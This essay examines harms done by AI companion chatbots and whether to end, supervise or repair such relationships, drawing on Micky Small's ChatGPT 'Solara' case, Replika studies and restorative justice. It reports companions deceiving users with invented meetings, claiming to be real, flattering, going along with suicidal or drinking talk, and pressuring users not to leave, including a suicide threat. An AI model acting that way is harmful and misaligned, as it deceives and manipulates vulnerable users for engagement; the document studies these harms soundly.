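# After an AI System Harms a User: Ending the Relationship, Supervising It, or Repairing It

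## AI companions, the harm they can do, and restorative justice

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are among the best-known products built for this purpose, but people also form such relationships with general assistants like ChatGPT. Some users say a companion has eased their loneliness or even held off suicidal thoughts. Others have been deceived, harassed or harmed more seriously, and there is little agreement about what should happen after such harm.

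Micky Small's experience is one of the better documented. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes her as a screenwriter in southern California who used ChatGPT to outline and workshop scripts. In the spring of 2025, the chatbot began producing messages about her past lives under the name Solara. Small says she never asked for role play. She already believed in past lives, but she was sceptical at first and kept asking whether any of this was real. ChatGPT never retracted its claims, and soon she was spending ten hours a day or more talking to it. It promised her a soulmate and set a meeting on a beach near Santa Barbara, just before sunset on 27 April. When she wanted reassurance that evening, it told her, "I am absolutely sure," according to chat logs quoted by CBS News in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

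Nobody came. When Small asked what had happened, ChatGPT replied in its ordinary voice and apologized for leading her to expect something in real life. It then returned to the Solara voice, offered excuses, and later gave her a new date, 24 May at 3:14 p.m., at a bookshop in Los Angeles. She went, and again nobody came. When she confronted the chatbot, it generated a fuller confession: "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice."

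Small talked to her therapist about what had happened and now helps moderate an online forum for people with similar stories. She still uses chatbots, but under her own rules. When she feels herself being drawn in, she forces the program back into what she calls "assistant mode". In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT she had been talking to.

People propose three responses to a harm like this, and Small's story includes a rough version of each. Termination means ending the relationship. The user can leave, someone can close a single character or account, or the company can withdraw the product for everyone, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o. Supervised continuation means letting the relationship go on under set conditions, with checks by someone other than the AI and consequences for a breach. Small's rules fall short of that because she is her own supervisor.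 Repair means acknowledging and explaining the harm, making amends and changing what caused it, whether or not the user ever comes back. The apology at the beach only acknowledged the harm, and Small was waiting in the bookshop four weeks later.

### How a companion works, and who pays for it

Solara was a character, a named personality that a user talks to. The model, GPT-4o, was the trained system that generated Solara's text while also generating text for many other people. OpenAI was the provider, the company that runs the product and can change or withdraw it.

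When a user sends a message on a typical companion app, the app's software combines it with the recent conversation, standing instructions that set out the character's name, history and manner, and whatever it retrieves from a store of memories about the user. The model generates a reply from all of this, and a safety filter may then block or replace it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) lists these components and adds routing, the software that sends a request to one version of the model or another. The components sometimes come from different companies, and the provider can change any one of them without changing the others.

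The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next except what the software gives back to it. A chatbot's apology may be apt, but it changes neither the model nor its instructions. Memory can make things worse as well as better. Small dates her trouble to April 2025, around the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. The memory feature may have contributed, but in the same month OpenAI also rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and nobody can separate the effects of the two from her logs alone.

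Lange calls the provider's position "constitutive control". The provider determines how the companion responds, can change that without anyone's agreement, and can end the companion altogether. No outsider holds all of those powers over a human friend. Users do choose names and personalities, but within limits the provider sets and can change. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role play from the app, and users who returned to companions they had had for months or years described them as "cold" or "a different person". According to *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Luka acted after an outcry from users who had received unwanted sexual advances, some of them after saying no. The removal addressed the complaint of one group of users but hurt another. A month later Luka restored the feature for some users in the second group.

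Providers earn from continued use. Luka had reserved erotic role play for paying subscribers, and it sells virtual outfits inside the app. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, argues that developers also need a steady supply of conversations to improve their models, which gives them a strong incentive to design companions that prolong the chat, for instance with probing questions. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that developers had actively trained models to flatter users because flattered users come back. OpenAI says that the flattery of April 2025 was unintended and that the company failed to catch it before launch. Even if that is so, a provider loses revenue when a harmed user leaves, so it has a conflict of interest if it also advises her whether to stay.

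A provider can also go out of business. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and said it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. The company cited legal, regulatory and operational pressures. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions the lawsuits by families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves.

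### How many people use them

The most reliable figures are for the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. According to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 42% of adults use them to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Four per cent of American adults is about ten million people. Among adults under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among people aged 65 and over, the shares are 2% and 1%.

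Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely with the question asked. Lange cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers by Robb and Mann in which 72% had used an AI companion, and one in three had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite much lower figures, with 16% of teenagers using chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support. The 72% presumably includes everyone who tried a companion out of curiosity.

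Platform user totals call for even more caution, because they are a poor guide to how many people talk to a companion regularly. Browning gives more than 660 million users for Microsoft's Xiaoice, 40 million for Replika and 25 million for Character.AI. Browning also repeats a *Harvard Business Review* ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025, but Pew's figures do not support that ranking for American adults.

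### What kinds of harm

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed catalogue of harmful behaviour by AI companions, though its data are already a little old. They drew on material that Replika users had posted on the forum r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023, mostly screenshots of conversations with the users' own comments. The team collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers read a random 2,000 and identified 13 harmful behaviours in six categories, and the team then used GPT-4o to label the rest. They counted harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3%.

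| Category | Share of harmful instances | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts such as theft or cruelty to animals (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False or misleading claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
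| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and hostility (6.4%), bigoted opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Simulating, encouraging or making light of drug and alcohol abuse (4.5%) or of self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user or misusing personal data, or appearing to |

Older lists of AI harms leave out the kind in the second row. When one user wrote that their daughter was being bullied, their AI companion replied with a remark about it being Monday. Another user was deeply hurt to discover that their Replika had been "unfaithful". Nothing had happened outside the text, but the user had been relying on the rules of a relationship and was harmed when the Replika broke them.

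The 29.3% does not measure how often Replika harmed people, because users chose what to post, and they post what is funny, touching or shocking. The count also includes behaviour that could have hurt someone but that nobody reported being hurt by. GPT-4o also seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers, who found harm in only 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, about 23%. The age of the material matters too, because a reply that changes the subject to the day of the week looks like a weak model losing track of the conversation, which current models do far less often.

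Nguyen and colleagues, writing in November 2026, used more recent conversations and a better method of collecting them. Replika and Character.AI users donated their chat histories, and annotators read 114 of these, from 110 adults, turn by turn. The team distinguished emotional overreliance from relational harm. Emotional overreliance is a pattern of use in which reliance on the AI becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. Relational harm is a bad outcome visibly linked to the AI. Behaviours relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and relational harm appeared in 10.5%.

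The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common behaviour on the list, present in 58 of the 72 conversations that showed any, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is what these products are for. The serious material was concentrated, with five conversations containing 60.7% of all the turns that the annotators marked for overreliance. The harms they found were mostly dependency and negative emotions such as distress and anger, and one conversation involved a divorce. These numbers can't be used to update the Replika percentages, because Zhang and colleagues counted what the AI did, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted what happened to the user. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded conversations that were purely role play, the setting in which most of Replika's physical aggression had occurred.

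The kind of harm also seems to depend on the companion's role. *Frictionless Love* (2026) collects 10,852 harms that users described in posts, and sorts companions into ten roles, from soulmate to philosopher. Damage to real-life relationships and personal goals came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). A coach's advice carries authority, and people act on it. But users' own accounts cannot show that the role caused the damage.

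### Manipulation, error and harmful compliance

Zhang and colleagues also classified the AI's role in each harm by who started the exchange and how directly the AI took part. They call the AI a perpetrator when it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, as with an unprovoked insult. It is an instigator when it introduces something harmful and leaves the user to act, for example by praising drugs. When the user starts, the AI is a facilitator if it joins in or helps, as when a user wanted to drink heavily and Replika replied, "It would be my pleasure to help you." It is an enabler if it approves of the behaviour or lets it pass, as when a user voiced a suicidal thought and the AI encouraged it.

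Harmful compliance covers the facilitator and the enabler roles, in which the user supplies the dangerous idea and the AI is at fault for going along with it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran simulated users, representing different at-risk groups, through set scenarios with companion apps and found that supportive or mirroring replies can reinforce harmful behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what the apps will say but not how it affects people. Still, it suggests that the warmth people want from a companion and its failure to object may be the same tendency.

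Factual errors are different. Replika once described the French Open as a golf tournament. Nobody gained from the mistake, the user could have checked the claim, and a correction would have fixed it.

Zhang and colleagues define manipulation as subtle influence over what a user thinks, feels or does, through means such as deception, guilt or pressure to buy. When a user apologised for not having enough coins for a necklace, Replika asked for one anyway. The researchers classify open coercion separately, as control. For example, a user who wondered about leaving work early was told they should, "because you want to spend more time with me". Neither label requires the model to have a motive. The request for a necklace brings in money for Luka whether or not the system wants one.

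The categories in the table overlap. Replika's statement that it no longer felt like an AI counts as misinformation, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that such claims serve to build intimacy. Such false claims can be deadly. Browning recounts the death in March 2025 of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive impairments after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had repeatedly assured him that it was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. No response aimed at his relationship with the chatbot could help him after that, and any repair would have to be with his family.

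Small's case involves several kinds of harm. The chatbot's claim about a meeting on the beach was false. Its insistence that the claim was true, each time she asked, was deception, which is a form of manipulation. Her own explanation is closer to compliance. She told Bond that the chatbot was "reflecting back to me what I wanted to hear" and expanding on it. The right response depends a good deal on which description fits. A false statement needs correcting, and a habit of going along with dangerous ideas needs firmer limits. Manipulation adds a further difficulty because it casts doubt on the user's later choices, including a choice to forgive and carry on.

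### Restorative justice

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes three traditions for responding to wrongdoing and applies them to AI. Punitive justice holds the wrongdoer to account through proportionate punishment, such as a fine or prison. Restorative justice starts from the needs of the person harmed and tries to repair the damage through acknowledgement, apology, dialogue and support. Transformative justice tries to change the conditions that allowed the harm, through institutional reform and a shift in who holds power. In Small's case, a fine on OpenAI would be punitive, while a law that stopped companies from profiting from longer conversations would be transformative. A restorative response would mean first asking Small how the two months had harmed her and what would help, then deciding who should provide it.

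Few responses to AI harm currently go as far as repair. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,060 incidents of all kinds in AIAAIC, a public repository built largely on news reports. Some form of acknowledgement followed in 54% of them, most often a statement from whoever was responsible. Only 15% led to any remedy and 6% to compensation. The count may have missed private settlements, but the gap between acknowledgement and remedy is wide.

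In criminal justice the term covers a range of practices, and definitions differ. Sherman, Strang and colleagues (2014), in *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?*, take the common core to be an attempt to repair the harm a crime has caused, in place of inflicting harm on the offender. Other writers put the weight on process: everyone whom the crime directly affected should have a part in deciding what the offender does about it. The best-studied form is the conference, a planned meeting of the harmed person, the responsible person and their supporters, which a trained facilitator prepares and runs. (Some trainers call the same thing "transformative justice" when they use it in workplaces and schools, which is confusing. Here that term means structural reform only.)

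Restorative justice has Indigenous roots. In 1989, New Zealand made Māori family group conferences its main way of handling youth crime, and Canadian sentencing circles also build on Indigenous justice. In North America, the practitioner and theorist Howard Zehr began arguing for restoration over retribution in the late 1970s and became an influential advocate of mediation between victims and offenders. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed much of the theory behind conferencing with his idea of reintegrative shaming, in which a community condemns the act but still accepts the person who did it as a member.

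Restorative justice conferences usually require that both the harmed person and the offender take part voluntarily, and that the offender has accepted responsibility beforehand. A conference, unlike a trial, is poorly suited to deciding whether the harm happened. Sherman and colleagues also require an identifiable victim in the studies they review. They excluded experiments on drink-driving and on shoplifting from companies because the offenders met nobody whose suffering they had caused and could empathise with.

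With an AI companion that problem is reversed. The harmed user is easy to identify, but it is hard to decide who should take the offender's place in a restorative process, because the character wrote the hurtful messages and only the company can change the model. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of such a process between a user and an AI companion, so any lesson from human cases is an inference, and has to be checked against this split between the character and the company.

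Restorative practice raises questions that apply whether the relationship is ended, supervised or repaired. One is whether someone who has come to depend on an AI companion can freely agree to stay, to leave or to hear an apology. Another is who should facilitate, since somebody has to screen the participants, prepare them and keep the process safe, and the provider has an interest in the outcome. A third is who can truthfully accept responsibility and then act on it.

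The last is repeat harm, the counterpart of reoffending. In human cases, this means the same person does the same thing again. Small's trip to the bookshop was a repeat in that sense, but a model talks to many people at once, and the next person harmed may be a stranger to the first. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, which hosts Small's support group. He told CBS News that he had heard from more than 400 people with stories like the one in his own family.

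## The case for ending the relationship

People who help victims of domestic abuse usually put safety first, rather than asking a victim to stay and find out whether the partner can change. The case for termination applies the same priority to users of AI companions. If a companion has manipulated, threatened or dangerously misled someone, that person should stop talking to it. Other steps, such as an inquiry or compensation, can come later and involve the company instead of the companion.

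Leaving an AI system differs from leaving an abusive partner in several ways, most of which strengthen the case for leaving. Someone who leaves a violent partner may lose her home, may share children with him, and may be in the greatest danger just after she goes. A user who deletes an app faces none of these problems. Prison does a human offender great harm, and a fair process has to take that into account, but on the ordinary view a chatbot has no interests to weigh against the user's safety, so nobody owes it a second chance.

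Some users feel obliged to stay with an AI companion. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, reprint a Reddit post from about 2022 by a Replika user who had realised that the chatbot's existence depended on the user's account. The user had not talked to it since, and worried that one day it would be left to "curl up in a ball" in a corner of its virtual space. Because a companion can persist indefinitely, the relationship has no natural endpoint, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this makes users feel obliged to carry on. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea. Such guilt is a poor reason to stay with a companion that has done harm, and leaving should be made easier for users who feel it.

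The last part of the argument is that the alternatives can keep the user talking to a system whose provider earns money from conversation. This applies to supervised continuation and to any repair that the character itself takes part in, such as an apology or a tender reconciliation. If a company has tuned its companion to hold people's attention, trying to repair the relationship may just give it another chance to do so. There is now some evidence on whether companions behave this way.

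### Leaving, closing a character, withdrawing a product

The three forms of termination differ in whom they protect and whom they hurt.

A user can leave on her own, without asking permission or proving that the AI companion harmed her. The companion's influence on her stops as soon as she leaves, but the model continues talking to other users.

A provider can close a single character. This makes sense when the problem comes from how someone wrote the character, and it spares people who use the same platform for something else. But users can easily undo the closure, and they often rebuild a lost character elsewhere from saved chats and descriptions. One wrote on Reddit, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that many users saw the companion as separate from the software that produced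 it and thought it could continue on a new host.

A provider can also withdraw the product from everyone. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed or ended its users' companions. Eleven were withdrawals, of which eight closed the whole service and three removed only a character or model. Withdrawal protects future users, including those who would never have complained, but it also takes the companion away from people it has never harmed. It can also come late, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o about nine months after Micky Small's trip to the bookshop.

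Ending the relationship is easiest to justify when the user wants to leave. It is much harder to justify withdrawing a product from everyone, and a company that does so should show that the harm is common or serious and that no milder measure would stop it.

### Companions that make leaving difficult

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how companions behave when a user pulls away. The University of Washington researchers studied 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Some used companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid, and others used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Ten of the relationships were ongoing.

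The researchers interviewed each participant by video call for an average of 66 minutes. They then invited participants to choose screenshots of important moments from their chat histories, using 13 prompts such as a milestone or a tense conversation. Thirteen participants shared material from their chats, including one who shared the entire history, so the researchers could read some of what the companions had written instead of relying only on participants' memories.

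The worst incident involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Another user had based her companion on a character in a book, a possessive man with a mental illness. She didn't know the book, and at first he seemed to be a gentleman. Later he told her she looked like an idiot and should change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with him, he replied, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew he wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her a lot, and she told the researchers she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

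The same woman said that her companion began making sexual remarks while she was typing out a scene in which the two of them were having dinner. She told it to stop and it apologised, but then it "would start doing the same weird stuff again". A 20-year-old woman using an app called Maoxiang received no apology. When she told her companion that she disliked the way it turned every topic towards sex, it answered that the relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

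Another participant, aged 23, quarrelled with her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO. It would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, and an argument used them up "really fast, and then you have to pay for more". The company could therefore charge her for making up with the companion.

Most of the behaviour in the study was milder. Companions ended nearly every reply with a question. One kept asking a user whether she truly loved it, even after she said she did. Another sent notifications to a woman who was visiting her human boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" A student had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but she began to doubt the decision during the farewell conversation. She still left, and when she logged in again years later to take part in the study, the companion told her it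 had missed her. Experiments by other researchers have also found companions making emotional appeals when users say goodbye.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns". The term extends the older idea of a deceptive or "dark" pattern, an interface that tricks people into spending money or time. These patterns exploit the user's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that she does what suits the product rather than her. Comforting an anxious partner or trying to patch up a quarrel is usually a good thing to do, but with an AI companion the same habits can keep her paying.

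A study of sixteen people cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people directly because they had posted about their relationships, so heavy users are probably overrepresented. Participants chose which chats to show, and stigma may have affected both who came forward and what they said. The most alarming evidence is even weaker, because the suicide threat and the broken apology both come from one woman, and apparently from one character, whose creator had modelled it on a controlling man. The link between quarrels and the paywall also rests on one person's account.

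The researchers conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but they inferred this from what the companions wrote, without seeing how the companies had built them. A model trained on many love stories might plead and sulk without anyone at the company intending it. Intent matters in judging the company's responsibility, but it hardly matters to the user, because a threat can keep her in the relationship either way. The study does establish that a user can set a clear limit, receive an apology and still find the companion doing the same thing a few messages later.

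### When the ending does the damage

The main objection to ending the relationship is that losing an AI companion can itself harm people. There is more evidence of this harm than there is about companions that try to keep users from leaving.

Replika's removal of erotic role play in February 2023 is the best-studied case. Besides the complaints about harassment, Luka faced pressure from a regulator, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). On 3 February Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It removed the feature worldwide without warning, and companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject".

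De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023, and used language models to classify their tone. Before the change, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative. The shift towards negative posts was larger than in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update that June. Posts containing words linked to mental health problems rose from 4 in 3,072 to 63 in 9,721, a fivefold increase in their share, though still under 1%. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described such struggles, and 24 mentioned the loss of the user's Replika as a cause.

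The researchers attribute the reaction to what they call identity discontinuity: users felt that the individual they knew had gone, even though the app still worked and the companion kept its name. To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would behave exactly as before, and others that it would turn cold and reject them. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 8 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion turned cold. The average for a cold companion was 39 if the company also offered a way back to the old version.

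In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn the loss of various things. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both studies measured reactions to an imaginary loss. Replika's chief executive also helped distribute the survey through the company's channels, which presumably reached its most devoted customers.

Replika survived, so those results concern a companion that changed. The Soulmate app closed later in 2023, about a week after the announcement. Jaime Banks, who studies how people relate to machines, collected written answers from 58 of its users around the time of the shutdown. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her findings, many described the loss as a death, sometimes a literal one, and most tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some users held digital funerals. These answers show what the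 closure meant to people, but 58 volunteers can't show what share of Soulmate's users suffered, or for how long.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after an outcry, and retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed posts from the #Keep4o campaign that followed the first removal. Some people had built their work around how the model behaved. Others had lost a companion, and many resented having no say in the change, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

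However, the strength of users' protest and grief does not show that the relationship was good for them. A companion that has manipulated people into depending on it will also have many defenders. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Users' grief is real even if the companion manipulated them, and they deserve care.

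Do and colleagues tried to measure the effect across platforms. Nineteen of their 30 cases had enough Reddit discussion to analyze, about 7.1 million posts and comments in total. They used classifiers to detect language typical of anxiety, depression and other kinds of distress, and compared the 90 days before each disruption with the two weeks after it. They used three unrelated forums to account for wider trends. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by about 11%, although the margin of error on the last figure includes no change.

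The averages combine kinds of change that had very different effects. Disruptions that removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or the intimate conversation a user came for, brought a larger rise in suicidal language than changes that left those things in place. The rise was 46% larger in terms of odds, with a plausible range from 10% to 91%. These figures describe what people wrote on forums and don't show how many were in danger. In most cases, the researchers also counted a change as a disruption only if users had visibly objected to it, so the sample leans towards changes that went badly.

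Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or legal reasons. One was Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, announced in October 2025 after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Some of those affected called it "absolute hell". Advocates of termination therefore can't dismiss the loss studies as a record of careless business decisions, because many of these endings are the kind they recommend.

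### Does it hurt less to leave by choice?

Users did not choose any of these losses. Do and colleagues excluded cases in which the user decided to leave, and De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine a companion that had vanished or changed on its own. Choosing to leave a companion that has harmed you is different, and there is much less evidence about how people feel afterward.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. They used a language model to find posts about endings in five Reddit communities, then closely analysed about 800 of them. People who had ended the relationship themselves put less effort into getting the companion back and wrote more often as if the matter was closed. The researchers think this is because these users knew who had ended it. After an update, by contrast, a user may believe that the real companion is still there behind a new filter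 and keep trying to reach it. One person described being unable to stop loading archives of old conversations into a chatbot, despite knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again".

The finding is plausible, but chosen endings were uncommon in the data, and people who leave and later return may be less likely to write a farewell post. Choosing to leave can still be painful. The paper opens with a married man who uninstalled an app because his role play as a prince with a female knight was taking over his thoughts. He wrote that he felt empty and broken.

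The results were less encouraging among the 16 young people in the Washington study. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper about them, reports that seven had broken up with their companions and that five later went back. One woman stopped because she doubted that the companion's affection was genuine, but she could not go more than a few days without someone to tell about her meals and small pleasures. She compared it to taking drugs. A man returned after about a year because he was lonely. Other participants lost interest fairly easily once their reason for starting had passed. One had finished his exams, and another had got over a breakup with a human boyfriend.

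Grief after an imposed loss seems to have at least two parts, bewilderment at a change the user neither chose nor understands, and loneliness. A user who decides to leave will probably feel less bewildered, but the loneliness comes back whoever ended the relationship. A harmed user's feelings may be even more mixed. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was frightened of it but also said it had helped her a lot with her doubts and worries, so she might miss it and still be right to have left.

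### Planning an ending

Advocates of termination can reply that most of the endings in these studies were handled badly. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues examined, only ten came with adequate notice and eight with any practical help, such as a way to save conversations, a refund or a mental health resource. Without such help, the immediate rise in lonely language was 49% larger in terms of odds, with an uncertainty range from 7% larger to more than double. The gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day and would have closed after about ten days, so practical help may do most of its good at the start.

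A better ending would give users notice. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Do and colleagues' own data are less clear. They found no immediate difference between announced and unannounced changes, but signs of depression increased more over the following days when users had not had proper warning. Notice can also prolong the harm, a problem outside the scope of the loss studies. If a companion has been encouraging someone to hurt herself, a week's notice gives it another week in which to do so. The provider could stop the chat at once but leave the old messages readable for a while, so that the user has time to adjust without further contact with the companion.

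A harmed user should also be able to keep a copy of her conversations. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, gave its users tools to export theirs when it turned to business customers. She may need the record for a complaint or a lawsuit, or to show a therapist what happened. She could also use it to rebuild the companion somewhere else. No file format will prevent that entirely, but a friend or adviser could hold the copy for her during the first few weeks after the relationship ends.

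Offering a way back to the old version reduced mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but here it would restore the companion that did the harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' findings also suggest that hope of a return can keep people trapped. An ending meant to protect a user should be final, and the provider should tell them so plainly.

When a user leaves, the character should have no chance to plead with her to stay. "Allow users to leave" is the first of Chen and Hiniker's recommendations to designers, and a provider could go further by keeping the character out of the farewell altogether. The provider can put the button that closes the account outside the chat, show a neutral confirmation and send no messages afterwards. This rules out some of the gentler ideas in the literature. Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew up sample screens for a cloud-shaped companion that suggests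 parting once the user has made progress with other people, and tells her that she will keep the skills she has practised. Knox and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were distressed when theirs died, but some of the pets instead found a partner and moved away. Nobody has yet tested the cloud designs on users. They might suit someone who is outgrowing a harmless companion. Small had already waited twice for a person a chatbot had invented, and would hardly have benefited from another invented story about where Solara had gone.

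Whether an exit lasts probably depends mainly on human support. One Reddit user who had got away from a companion followed strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character. The user had worked these out with a different, non-romantic AI assistant, but wrote that what mattered most was that "I did not stay alone in my own head with it." Small had a therapist and later a forum of people with similar stories.

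Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that guiding people from an AI companion towards human company assumes they have such company, and some users may not. Two of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed show what users could lose if the relationship ended. One woman said that she took her psychiatric medication much more reliably because her companion nudged her. A young autistic man, with his family's encouragement, used his companions to calm himself during meltdowns between therapy appointments. If either of them had to leave a companion after it did some harm, somebody would have to take over the reminders or be available during the next meltdown. Without such a person, the user would be safe from the companion but would lose help that worked, and would have a good reason to go back.

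## The case for continuing under supervision

Continuing under supervision would suit someone like the woman whose companion kept her taking her medication, if the companion had also harmed her in some limited way. Ending the relationship would stop both the harm and the reminders, whereas supervision would try to stop only the harm.

How much such users would lose is uncertain. Browning cites a Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika, more than 63% of whom said it had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. New York State gives older people free AI companions, and Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* mentions good reports from those who have them. But this evidence comes from users who may be attached to the product. Huntington also recounts the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered dummy for fifteen hours a day whether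 or not it gave them milk. They grew up listless and later abused their own young. A supervisor should therefore give more weight to what the companion does for the user, such as getting her to take her tablets, than to how much she loves it.

Supervision is also worth trying first because some harms have a cause that somebody can find and fix, such as a faulty update or a line in the character's instructions. If the fix fails, the supervisor can still end the relationship, but a user who deletes her companion may never get the same one back. Some people who lose a companion rebuild it on another platform, where nobody knows what it did before, which is probably less safe than keeping the original under supervision.

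### What a provider can change

The character's instructions are the quickest thing to change. If they describe a jealous lover, the provider can delete the jealousy, and the new text applies from the next reply. The provider can also add an instruction to every character on the platform at once. But instructions steer the model without changing its training. After a long chat full of jealous scenes, the model may continue that pattern despite the new instructions.

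A companion's stored memory needs separate attention. If it includes a note that the user's friends always let her down, the software may keep supplying that note to the model long after someone has rewritten the instructions. Deleting the note stops this, though the model can still generate the same idea again. Wiping the whole store is more thorough, but it also deletes useful notes, such as those on her medication.

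The provider can also set the output filter to block more replies. Filters work best on harmful content that is recognizable from a single message, such as instructions for suicide. Messages that isolate the user are harder to catch because the harm depends on context. "Stay in with me tonight" is kind if the user has flu, but worrying if it is the fourth time that week. Filtering also leaves the model unchanged, so the model will keep producing harmful drafts and some will get through.

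Usage limits cap the time a user spends with the companion, enforce breaks or stop notifications. They reduce the user's exposure to everything the companion says, good and bad, but don't change what it says.

Retraining changes the model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's method. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal replies. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To make a model less possessive, a provider could add a signal that penalises possessive replies. The change would reach every user and every character running on that model, including those with no problem, so it is a poor tool for repairing one relationship. Retraining is also slow and can upset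 the balance between signals, and the provider would need separate evidence that the improvement lasts.

A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. It can be quick, because the old version already exists and the provider knows how it behaves. But it helps only if the harmful behavior began with the newer version, and it does not change the user's saved memories or the character's instructions.

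Any of these changes can make a companion feel like somebody else, which distressed Replika users in 2023. A supervisor should make the narrowest change that is likely to work, and the provider should tell the user what changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these remedies within a few days of each other. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, but OpenAI also lists worse effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night, the same night Micky Small waited on the beach, they changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the company's own instructions to the model, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

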